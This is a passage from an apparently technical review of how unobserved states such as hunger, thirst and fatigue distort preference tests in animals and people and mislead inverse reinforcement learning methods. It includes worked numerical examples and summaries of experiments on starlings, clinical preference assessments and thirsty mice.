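In the birds without supplements, Schuck-Paim and colleagues also found an apparent violation of the basic rule that adding an option should never increase an existing option's share of choices. The quick option took a larger share when the slow decoy was available than in two-way choices during the leaner treatment. But when the researchers compared two-way and three-way choices within the same treatment, where intake was equal, the violation disappeared. The food the decoy had supplied explained the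 shift, and the decoy's presence at the moment of choice made no detectable difference.

With six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoy itself, and only one of the two violations the researchers predicted was statistically significant. The direction of the change is stronger evidence, because theories in which animals compare options feature by feature predict that the slow decoy should make the large option more attractive, but the birds' preference for it weakened.

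Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that extra food is worth more to a hungrier bird, which therefore loses more by taking the smaller reward. The drive formula also gives extra food more value when an animal is hungrier. They also found that better-fed birds took longer to start pecking, so these birds may simply have paid less attention to the choice.

The paper applies the same reasoning to an earlier experiment on gray jays, which store food. Before the main test, jays from one group had collected about 62 raisins each, and jays from another had collected about 25. The second group was later more willing to reach deep into a tube, where a bird is presumably more exposed, for a larger reward. The original researcher saw this as a bias caused by the earlier options, but the birds with smaller stores may have needed the food more. Testing this reinterpretation would still require an experiment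 that equalizes the stores.

### Values learned while hungry

Giving every animal the same meal before a test does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) trained starlings on two food sources, one when the birds were hungry and the other after they had eaten. When both sources delivered food after 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the one they had used while hungry. In separate treatments, the researchers lengthened the delay for that source. Although the birds had not misremembered the delays, they became indifferent only when it reached 17.5 seconds, 75% longer than the delay for the other source.

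According to a review by Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, experiments on pigeons, fish and grasshoppers consistently found that the animals' state during learning affected their preferences, but their state at the time of the choice did not.

A fixed reward function can produce this pattern if the animal stores the reward it received. With the drive formula from earlier (n = 4, m = 2, and no other need), a unit of food is worth 5 to a bird that is three units short and 3 to a bird that is two units short. A bird that has stored these values for two food sources will prefer the source it used when it was hungrier, even after the bird is full. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reproduces such preferences in a computer model whose learning signal depends on the animal's state. The stored values resemble those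 of the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets when they were no longer hungry.

In the decoy experiment, the starlings learned about the options and chose between them in the same sessions, so the shift could have come from their state during learning or their state when choosing. Their preference changed within each session, which suggests that their state when choosing mattered too. This is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion.

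Recent meals can also change preferences without satiation. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found that cuttlefish normally chose two shrimps over one. After six rewarded choices of one shrimp over none, they later chose the single shrimp more often. Fullness could have explained this change, so the researchers fed other cuttlefish six small shrimps without giving them choices, and these animals still preferred two. Feeding without choice is a simple way to test whether the food or the experience of choosing caused a change.

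### Choosing next week's snack

When people say in advance what they want, their present hunger affects the answer. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The choices were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. The researchers assumed that people would be full after lunch and hungry in the late afternoon. A week later, the researchers returned with all the snacks and let people choose again.

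| State when planning | State when eating | Planned to have fruit | Of these, switched a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% |

When people planned a snack, their choice depended on how hungry they were at that moment as well as how hungry they expected to be when they ate it. Expecting to be hungry lowered the share choosing fruit by 30 to 34 percentage points, and being hungry while planning lowered it by another 18 to 22 points. If a snack's value depends on hunger, only hunger at the time of eating should affect the choice.

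Economists call this projection bias. In the usual model, a person predicts the future value of something as

(1 − α) × its value in the future state + α × its value in the present state,

where α runs from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 1, for someone who ignores the coming change. If the share of people choosing fruit rises in proportion to its predicted value, the average effects in this experiment, 20 points for present hunger and 32 for future hunger, imply an α of about 0.38. The reward function can stay fixed while the person misjudges one of its future inputs.

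Read and van Leeuwen used time of day as a proxy for hunger. People may also be more tired or bored in the late afternoon, and the design can't separate these effects from those of hunger.

The last column of the table shows that even people who were full on both occasions mostly abandoned their plan to eat fruit, although their hunger had hardly changed. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to impatience, because an unhealthy snack brings more pleasure now and its harms come later. The rate of switching varies between studies. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) describes another Dutch study in which 27% switched to a candy bar or waffle after a week. A gap between planned and actual choices therefore measures satiation only if the researcher also compares people whose state stayed the same.

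### Asking tired people about work

Fatigue affects predictions in a similar way. In the model in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021), D(e) is the total unpleasantness of working for a time e, and D′(s) is the unpleasantness of carrying on at time s. A person who has already worked for a time s perceives the total as

(1 − α)D(e) + αD′(s)e.

Suppose that D(e) = e²/2, so the unpleasantness of continuing equals the number of hours worked. The pay is worth 6 per hour and α is 0.3. Before starting, the person expects the unpleasantness at hour e to be 0.7e and plans to work about 8.6 hours. After three hours, they expect it to be 0.7e + 0.9 and plan to stop at about 7.3 hours. They actually stop at 6 hours, when their present and predicted feelings match. With constant pay, this person stops at the right time despite having planned badly. A researcher who asked about the plan at the start,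 after three hours and at six hours would get three different answers, even though the person's reward function never changed.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people decide over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do, at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. People chose 4% to 12% fewer tasks when they decided just after working than when they decided before. They also chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. If a researcher ends a work session by asking how much more someone will do today, both effects lower the answer.

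Asking someone else does not avoid the problem. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) asked one group how willing they were to continue a dull task after doing different amounts of it. A second group, who had also worked on the task, guessed the first group's answers. They projected their own current feelings onto the first group, even when that group was plainly in a different state. A tired carer or researcher may therefore underestimate how much someone else is willing to do.

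### Preference tests in clinics and classrooms

Teachers and therapists who work with people with developmental disabilities often use preference assessments to find rewards that will help someone learn. The person typically chooses between pairs of items, and the results may determine which rewards the person receives for some time.

Gottschalk, Libby and Graff (2000), in *The Effects of Establishing Operations on Preference Assessment Outcomes*, repeated such assessments with four people under three conditions: equal access to every item beforehand, 48 hours without one of the items, and free access to one item for the 10 minutes just before the test. Preference for that item rose after deprivation and fell after free access. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but four participants are too few to show how large it usually is.

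*The Effects of Establishing Operations on Preferences* (2005) reports that deprivation and satiation also affected choices of toys and leisure items in three people with developmental disabilities and three preschool children. How much attention someone has recently had can also affect their choices. *The Effects of Presession Exposure to Attention* (2000) reports an experiment in which the one participant chose differently after ten minutes of playing alone than after ten minutes of free play.

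These effects take different amounts of time and vary between people. Harper's *The Effects of Different Immediate Histories of Reinforcement on Subsequent Responding* reviews an experiment in which people went without a favorite activity for 15 minutes, two hours or one to four days. They spent little time on it after the shortest break and more after the longer ones. In another experiment, one participant's efforts to earn food fell further the longer they had free access to it, while another's fell by about the same amount after every period. Free access to leisure items made little difference, unlike in the 2005 study.

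Testing can cause satiation even if participants haven't had the item beforehand. Harper describes an experiment in which people earned food by pressing a panel in seven five-minute sessions, with five-minute breaks between them. Seven of the nine participants pressed less as the sessions went on. In a different study, one participant who had just received 15 minutes of praise began running away from the person giving it.

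O'Reilly et al. (2009) warn that researchers rarely check whether a period of access has caused satiation. A short taste can remind someone how good a food is and make them work harder for it. This effect might explain some of the contradictory results, and it makes the length of access alone a poor measure of satiation.

### Estimating satiation from a series of choices

Marketing researchers have long faced the same problem with shoppers, who change brands even when prices and promotions stay the same. They call this variety seeking and have often attributed it to a taste for change itself. In 1982, Leigh McAlister instead modeled it as a result of satiation. In that model, people favor products that supply attributes, such as sweetness, that they have recently had too little of. A person who has just had one sweet drink may therefore be less likely to choose another.

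Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, use a simpler model in which each option causes satiation only with itself. A "bandit" is a standard problem in machine learning, in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options and learns what each one pays. Here the payoff falls with repetition and recovers during a break. Without the random noise in the full version, each option follows

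s′ = γ(s + u) and value = b − λs.

Here, s is the current level of satiation, and u is 1 if the person has just chosen the option and 0 if not. The value of the option when fresh is b, and λ is the strength of satiation's effect. The symbol γ is the share of satiation that remains after each step, not the discount factor.

In an example with invented numbers, option A has a fresh value of 10 and option B a fresh value of 8, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 7 for both. The chooser always takes whichever option is worth more at that moment.

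| Step | Satiation with A | Satiation with B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 6.50 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 8.25 | 4.50 | A |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 5.63 | 6.25 | B |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 7.81 | 3.63 | A |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 5.41 | 5.81 | B |

The person alternates between A and B forever. Satiation settles at 2/3 for the option they have just taken and 1/3 for the other, which lowers the recent option's value by an extra 7 × 1/3 ≈ 2.33. B's fresh value is only 2 lower than A's, so the person always switches to B after taking A. A researcher who counts the choices finds an even split and may wrongly conclude that the person is indifferent. Any two options whose fresh values differ by less than 2.33 would give the same even split in the long run, so a researcher can learn little from the counts about the size of the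 preference. The first choice does show which option is better when fresh.

Alternating is also a good strategy, earning about 6.67 per choice in the long run, whereas always taking A would eventually earn only 3. Leqi and colleagues prove that cycling through the options is optimal when they are identical and there is no noise. When the options differ, it is sometimes better to let the best one recover for longer than a greedy chooser would.

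If the person rates each experience, the researcher can recover the hidden numbers. Three helpings of A in a row would receive ratings of 10, 6.5 and 4.75. The first rating is b. The ratings fall by 3.5 and then by 1.75, and dividing the second drop by the first gives γ = 0.5. Dividing the first drop by γ gives λ = 7. Real ratings are noisy, so Leqi and colleagues' algorithm tries each option many times to estimate its parameters before planning ahead. But it has to observe the reward after each choice, and a list of purchases or key presses doesn't include those rewards.

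The model's assumption that each option satiates only itself will often be wrong, since eating a large pizza also makes pasta less attractive. Choices alone may also not show whether someone switched because of satiation or a taste for change. A long break before the next choice could help distinguish the two. Someone who had switched because of satiation would go back to A, but someone who enjoyed change might still choose whatever they had not had last.

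### Pooling answers from different states

Researchers often combine many choices into one ranking without recording the state in which the person made each choice. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a common method, gives each option a a score u(a) and assumes that

probability of choosing a over b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that also depend on something missing from the data, which it calls hidden context. Its examples include an annotator's identity and the day of the week, and hunger would also count. It proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

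Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a sandwich and an apple, and is hungry for 40% of the choices and full for the other 60%. The sandwich is worth 10 to them when they are hungry and 1 when they are full. The apple is worth 4 when they are hungry and 2 when they are full. On average, the sandwich is worth 4.6 and the apple 2.8. But the person picks the apple whenever they are full, which is 60% of the time, so the apple gets the higher score.

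More data of the same kind would not fix the ranking. If the sandwich were worth 5 to a hungry person instead of 10, every choice would be the same, but the sandwich's average value would be 2.6 and the apple would be better. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. Their proof assumes that a person in a given state always picks the better option. If people made more mistakes when two options were close in value, their errors would reveal something about how strongly they felt, but only if the researcher knew how errors depend on value.

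The Borda rule can also create an apparent decoy effect. If we add a dry roll, worth 6 to a hungry person and 0 to a full one, to the first set of values, the sandwich beats the roll in both states, while the apple beats it only when the person is full. The sandwich now wins 70% of its comparisons on average and the apple 60%, so the sandwich moves above the apple even though the person's choices between the two have not changed. Unlike in the starlings, the decoy changes the measured preference here even if the person has eaten none of it.

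Pooling does little harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, pooling preserves the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Hunger is unlikely to meet this condition, because it raises the value of a sandwich more than that of an apple. Pooling also preserves the ranking if hunger changes the values without changing their order. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys' preference scores appeared stable across hunger states. Pooling might therefore work reasonably well for a set of similar foods and badly for a choice between food and rest.

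Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden context. Their method estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single score, then calculates how much of the variation the options themselves explain. In one version, tested on people's choices between chatbot responses, the options explained 89% of the variation when people had judged only helpfulness and 77% when they had judged only harmlessness. The share fell to 53% when the two sets of choices were combined without labels. A low share is a sign that a variable is missing, but it does not identify which one. It could be hunger, a difference between people or a change in the instructions.

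### Reducing the distortion

The simplest remedy is to leave more time between questions, although this makes the test longer. In the example with options A and B, one idle step between choices changes the pattern to A, A, B, and two idle steps are enough for the person to choose A every time. But waiting can also distort preferences. Gottschalk and colleagues found that two days without an item raised its value above the level in their control condition, so there may be no waiting time that leaves someone neither satiated nor deprived.

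Testers can avoid much of the satiation by delivering only a few of the chosen items. In the experiments on fatigue, Müller and colleagues kept people from tiring much by having them carry out only one in ten of their choices. This works for people who understand the arrangement, but animals and some clinical patients have to experience the results of their choices. Healthy adults may also misjudge what they will want when the item arrives.

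Randomizing question order prevents one item from always coming up when people are hungry or full. It would have spread the effect of Titus getting tired of grapes more evenly over the comparisons, but it would not have prevented that effect. The ranking still reflects the mixture of states that occurred during the test, and the added variation means researchers need more answers.

Recording when the person last had each item takes little effort and lets the researcher check for satiation afterwards. But the amount matters too. Another helping of A is worth 6.5 one step after a single helping, but only 4.75 one step after two in a row. A useful record would therefore include quantities and recent meals, which people often forget and animals can't report.

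A more demanding approach is to ask the same questions in several states. Ten items make 45 pairs, so testing every pair when someone is hungry, moderately full and very full takes 135 questions. This approach may also require withholding food or favorite activities, which needs a good justification when the person has little control over their own life. For animals, the starling results suggest that the researcher should also match the states in which the animals first learned about each item. This testing produces a separate ranking for each state. Combining the rankings requires knowing how often each state occurs and how much the person gains from each item in that state, and the choices alone may not reveal those gains.

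Modeling satiation directly makes better use of a long series of choices, particularly when the person also gives ratings. It requires assumptions about how quickly satiation fades and which items reduce the desire for others, and a flexible model may fit the series well even if those assumptions are wrong. A fairer test is to fit the model to part of the data and check whether it predicts what the person chooses after a long break or an unexpected helping.

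## What does a learner conclude when it cannot see the need?

People can report when they last ate, but a learner that infers rewards from recorded behavior often has only locations and actions. Most IRL methods then fit a single reward function to all of that data. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a similar gap in aerial recordings of traffic, which don't show the tail lights that drivers react to. A better camera would record the tail lights but not an internal state such as thirst.

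### Averaging over a hidden need

Suppose a demonstrator, the person or animal whose behavior the learner observes, keeps coming to a fork where one path leads to water. It takes that path 95% of the time when thirsty and 5% of the time otherwise, and it is thirsty on 30% of its visits. The learner sees it turn towards water on

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32,

or 32%, of its visits. In general, the learner sees the policy

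π(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) π(a|s, h).

The demonstrator's overall probability of taking action a in state s is the average of its probabilities of taking a in each internal state h, weighted by how often it is in h when it reaches s.

To infer rewards from choices, the learner needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how choices depend on reward. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value, including later rewards, and β sets how closely choices follow value. With β = 1, the learner infers that the two paths differ in value by log(0.32/0.68) ≈ −0.75, which is a mild dislike of water. The true difference is about +2.94 when the demonstrator is thirsty and −2.94 when it isn't.

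The learner's estimate predicts choices well as long as the demonstrator is thirsty as often as before. If someone keeps the demonstrator thirsty, it turns towards water 95% of the time, but the learner still predicts 32%. If hot weather makes the demonstrator thirsty on 60% of visits, it turns towards water 59% of the time, and a learner that starts afresh concludes that the demonstrator likes water.

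The learner can fit the behaviour perfectly without the need, so it gets no warning that anything is missing. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. The order of the choices contains a clue, because thirst lasts and trips to the water will cluster, but a policy that depends only on the present place does not capture this pattern.

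The weights p(h|s) also differ between places. Suppose the path to the water has a second fork, where the demonstrator again chooses the water 95% of the time when thirsty and 5% when not, and its thirst doesn't change on the way. It is thirsty on 89% of the visits that get this far (0.285/0.32), so it continues towards the water 85% of the time. The learner now has to explain what looks like a mild dislike of water at the first fork and a strong liking at the second. A single reward function can do this only by adding something like a penalty for entering the path, though no such penalty exists.

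Learners that copy behavior without inferring a reward have the same problem. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that such a learner ends up with the expert's policy averaged over whatever the learner can't see. In one of their examples, one of three unlocked doors hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide −2. A fourth door always gives 1 but needs a code. The expert knows which door hides the 2, so it always earns 2. Its imitator opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns −2/3 on average, although it could have earned 1 by working out the code.

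According to *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), hidden information does no harm if the expert's action doesn't depend on it given what the learner sees. Thirst meets this condition when it doesn't affect the choice, or when the recording contains enough about past drinks to work out how thirsty the demonstrator is. *RAIL* proposes training the expert to use only information that the learner will have. This works for a simulated expert, but an animal can't ignore its thirst.

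### Which mistake the learner makes

The same behavior can support wrong conclusions other than a mild dislike of water. Which one the learner reaches depends on its assumptions about the demonstrator.

| Assumption | Conclusion | Prediction if the demonstrator stays thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| One reward and no mistakes | The two paths are equally good | Any mix of choices |
| One reward and a known level of noise | It mildly dislikes water | Water 32% of the time |
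| One reward, high stakes and unknown noise | It strongly dislikes water but often errs | Water 32% of the time |
| A separate fixed reward for each recording | Some demonstrators love water and others avoid it | Water 95% of the time for some, 5% for others |
| One demonstrator whose reward changes | Its liking for water comes and goes | Depends on when the model expects a change |

The noise level matters because choices at the fork reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. A difference of −0.75 with β = 1 and a difference of −7.5 with β = 0.1 both give a choice probability of 32%. A learner that expects a large difference in value will therefore infer a low β and judge the demonstrator to be irrational.

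If its recordings are short, the learner is likely to conclude that there are several types of demonstrator. Suppose each recording covers ten visits and thirst doesn't change in that time. About 30% of the recordings then show an animal that nearly always chooses water, and the rest show one that nearly always avoids it. A keeper might then give water only to the "water lovers", although the others will be thirsty tomorrow. In a 2017 essay on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans warn that internet services hold many short snapshots of different people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan. Following each individual for longer would help with this and show the learner that an individual's choices change.

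### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans write mainly about misspecification, where the truth is outside the set of explanations a model includes. They warn that a good plan can look irrational if the agent has more information than the observer thinks, which applies directly to hidden needs.

They also simulate a learner that moves from one mistaken conclusion to another. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. The learner estimates from her choices how much she values finishing, assuming that she chooses well apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she does the task, its estimate returns almost to where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present,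 never becomes confident that she doesn't care. A learner that doesn't account for thirst could make the same two mistakes about an animal that ignores water for hours and then drinks.

Choosing the model that predicts best may not prevent such errors. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a model that includes the goal could predict less accurately if it gets a few details wrong.

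Rare needs create the same difficulty. If the demonstrator at the fork is thirsty on only 1% of its visits, a learner that always predicts the path away from water is right 94.1% of the time, compared with 95% for a learner that can see thirst. Observing thirst improves accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a researcher who judges models by accuracy has little reason to include it, even if the demonstrator's survival depends on that 1% of visits.

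### How much information would have to be missing?

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider doctors who correctly give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. But the data are equally consistent with the doctors making no mistakes and the dataset lacking a variable. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to assume either that the dataset is complete or that the doctors decide well. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors decide well, and ask how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to be close to optimal.

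They give each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, a hidden factor zₙ and look for the smallest set of factors that explains the actions:

minimize Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ.

Here xₙₜ is what the dataset contains about step t, aₙₜ is the action, and π* is the optimal policy for a reward that can depend on zₙ. The threshold ζ sets how closely the policy must match the actions. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL.

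The size of zₙ means nothing unless the model limits how it enters the reward, because halving every zₙ and doubling its effect would leave the behavior unchanged. Benac and colleagues therefore use the reward

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ,

where all episodes share r̄. Each κ is a bell-shaped bump centered on a point μₖ in the space of recorded features. When x is near that point, zₙ,ₖ,ₐ raises or lowers the reward for action a. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and it counts once per episode, however many decisions it affects.

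In the first phase, the algorithm sets every zₙ to zero and fits the shared reward to explain as much as possible from the recorded data alone. In the second, it freezes that reward and fits the hidden factors and the positions of the bumps, with a penalty on the size of the factors. Another penalty keeps the policy for zₙ = 0 close to the policy from the first phase, so any improvement must come from the hidden factors.

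Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent moves to a central square and turns left or right according to a hidden variable. Two versions add a second turn, which depends either on the same variable or on another one. In the cancer simulator, an expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy, and the researchers hide some of the patient's measurements from the learner. The third dataset covers 1,684 real intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The navigation accuracies below cover only the places where the agent has to turn.

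| Task | What the learner sees | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with hidden factors | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
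| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracies are weak evidence that information is missing, because the method fits each zₙ to the actions in its own episode. In the intensive-care data, 30 bumps and four possible actions give 120 adjustable numbers per stay, but an average stay has only about 60 decisions. The penalty pushes many of these towards zero, but the match would probably improve even if the doctors had chosen partly at random.

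The sizes grew as the researchers hid more useful information, and hardly changed when they added weakly predictive features to the intensive-care data. The two navigation tasks with two turns make a particularly fair comparison because they have the same layout and rewards and differ only in whether one or two hidden variables control the turns. In the navigation tasks, the hidden factors also had most of their effect near the turns, where ordinary IRL failed.

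A large zₙ still doesn't prove that the dataset lacks anything. A doctor's mistakes or habits can require a hidden factor just as an unrecorded blood pressure can. The mice that kept choosing food after thirst had become their larger need are a similar case, because the method would attribute their persistence to missing information about their needs.

### Can a fixed factor stand in for thirst?

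Each zₙ is fixed for a whole episode, but thirst rises and falls. Benac and colleagues argue that a fixed factor loses nothing in principle, because it could encode the missing variable's entire history. But in their formula, zₙ affects the reward only through the recorded features, so its effect can change during an episode only if those features change.

The mouse drinks, walks twice and drinks again, starting each of these four steps at the same spout. If the recording contains only the mouse's location, zₙ changes the reward for drinking by the same amount at every step, so no value of zₙ can explain why the mouse drinks at some steps and walks at others.

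Recording the time removes this obstacle, because the method can then place bumps at particular times. In the cancer simulator with time only, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large bumps near those months. But a mouse that gets thirsty fifty times in a night could need about fifty bumps, and the size of zₙ would grow with each one. If a rule for how thirst changes supplies the rest, the missing information might be a single number, the mouse's thirst at the start of the night. The bumps also contain no such rule, so bumps that fit Monday night would not predict when the mouse drinks on Tuesday, or that water delivered straight to its stomach would delay the next drink.

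The framework in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) is closer to thirst in that its hidden variables can change at every step and the part that the expert sees enters the reward. The paper's examples are seasonal patterns and outside events, which don't depend on what the expert has just done. Thirst does, since a drink makes the next one less valuable.

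A researcher could adapt the method of Benac and colleagues by cutting a long recording into episodes short enough that thirst hardly changes within each one. Each zₙ would then reflect the level of thirst in its episode, and the researcher could check whether zₙ rises with time since the last drink. However, short episodes contain few choices. The researcher could also add the time and size of the last drink to the recorded features and run the method again. If the hidden factors became much smaller, thirst would probably account for much of what had been missing from those features.

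### When is a wrong model harmless?

Skalse and Abate study when a learner with the wrong behavioral model still finds the right reward. Suppose a true reward R* produces the demonstrator's policy g(R*), but the learner assumes that rewards produce policies according to f. The learner will settle on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, meaning that both have the same optimal policies or, on a stricter definition, rank all policies in the same order.

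Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior is not robust to any misspecification. By contrast, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. Getting β wrong is harmless even on the stricter definition, because it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant.

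These results assume that the learner knows the full set of states, so they don't directly cover a missing need, but the condition that the best action is the most frequent one is still a useful guide. At the fork, the demonstrator most often turns away from water, which is wrong when it is thirsty. But if it chose water 95% of the time when thirsty and 60% otherwise, the learner would see it choose water 70.5% of the time and correctly conclude that the path to water is better. Leaving out a need is less harmful when the need changes only how strongly the demonstrator prefers its best option.

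A learner that judges policies by how often the demonstrator makes each choice can go wrong even when it only has to find the best policy that ignores thirst. Suppose the demonstrator is thirsty on 30% of visits, and the path to water is worth 10 more than the other path when it is thirsty and 1 less when it isn't. Suppose also that it errs 5% of the time, however much is at stake. Always turning towards water then gains an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 more per visit than always turning away. But the demonstrator turns away on 68% of visits, so the learner recommends always turning away, which is the worse policy.

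Adding thirst to the state removes this problem, but the learner then needs to know how thirst changes, which is part of the transition function. Skalse and Abate (2022) presumed that a slightly wrong transition function or discount factor would lead to similar optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed under the standard models. However small the error, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can reach half its maximum, at which point the two have almost nothing in common.

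In an example with invented numbers, a learner believes that a drink quenches thirst 90% of the time and fails the other 10%. A reward of 1 for a success and −9 for a failure then averages zero, and so does a reward of 1,000 for a success and −9,000 for a failure. The learner therefore can't tell from the demonstrator's choices whether the true reward includes either one. If drinks actually fail 20% of the time, the larger version averages −1,000 per drink and outweighs the rest of the reward.

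This is a worst case, and few learners would propose such a strange reward. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the set of possible rewards could rule out cases like this, as long as the set still includes the true reward. The drive formula is one such limit, since it has only a set point for each need and two exponents. It would protect the learner only if the demonstrator's reward had that form.

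A learned reward can also fail when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models, the ambiguity in a correctly inferred reward is harmless in the environment where the learner inferred it, but good results aren't guaranteed in a new one. Observing the demonstrator in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the hidden need is for water, these could include places where water is scarce and places where it is plentiful.

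Until it has such data, the learner could avoid committing to one explanation. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) takes this approach to imitators that lack the expert's information, using a prior, or initial set of probabilities, for the costs that the demonstrations don't reveal. A demonstrator that chose water only when thirsty would also produce the 32% seen at the fork if it were thirsty on 40% of visits and chose water on 80% of those, or if it were thirsty on 64% of visits and chose water on half of those. A learner that considered these possibilities along with the true one would predict that a demonstrator kept thirsty chooses water between 50% and 95% of the time.

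## What have switching-reward methods found in thirsty mice?

The animal at the fork is invented, but researchers face the same problem when they infer rewards from real animals. Five methods from 2022 to 2026 use rewards that change over time to explain Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of ten thirsty mice, each of which had seven hours in the maze. The papers on all five mention thirst or satiation as a reason for the changes, but none of the models has a thirst variable that rises with time and falls when the mouse drinks.

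### Rewards that drift

In dynamic IRL, which Ashwood and colleagues introduced in 2022, the reward at location s and time t is

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s).

Each uₖ is a goal map that assigns a number to every location, and αₖ,ₜ is the weight of that map at time t. The weights change by a small random amount each second. The fitting algorithm adjusts the maps to make the recorded paths more probable while holding the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights while holding the maps fixed. It repeats both steps until the fit stops changing.

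The researchers divided the seven hours of recordings into trips from the home cage into the maze and back, then used a clustering algorithm to pick out 200 similar trips. They fitted the model to 160 of these and tested it on the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water spout and the other with a high reward at home. A third map was nearly a copy of the water map. The water map had the larger weight at first, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding than water.

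Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the mice entered the maze because they were thirsty, and that satiation and fatigue then set in. Six seconds is little time for fatigue to develop, but 199 of the 200 trips reached the spout within eight seconds, so the change came at about the time of the drink. The choice of data also made this result likely, because a set of similar trips from home to the spout and back will produce one map for the way out and another for the way back. The researchers also added seconds at home to the shorter trips, which makes home look slightly more attractive towards the end.

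These mice spent most of their time in the maze exploring, but the model fitted to them has no separate "explore" map. Such a map appeared only when the researchers fitted the model to the mice that had free water in their cage.

In 200 simulated trips of eight seconds, dynamic IRL sent the mouse to the water 191 times, while two older methods that fit a single reward for each location never did. This is evidence against a fixed reward that depends only on location, but it doesn't test a fixed reward that also depends on thirst.

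All 200 trips share the same weights. The value of water therefore depends on how many seconds ago the mouse left home, and is the same whether the mouse last drank two minutes ago or an hour ago.

### Rewards that switch

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaces the drifting weights with separate modes and a table of probabilities for switching between them at each step. If the table gives a 10% chance of leaving the "thirsty" mode, that chance stays the same however long the mouse has been in the mode and whether or not it has just had a drink.

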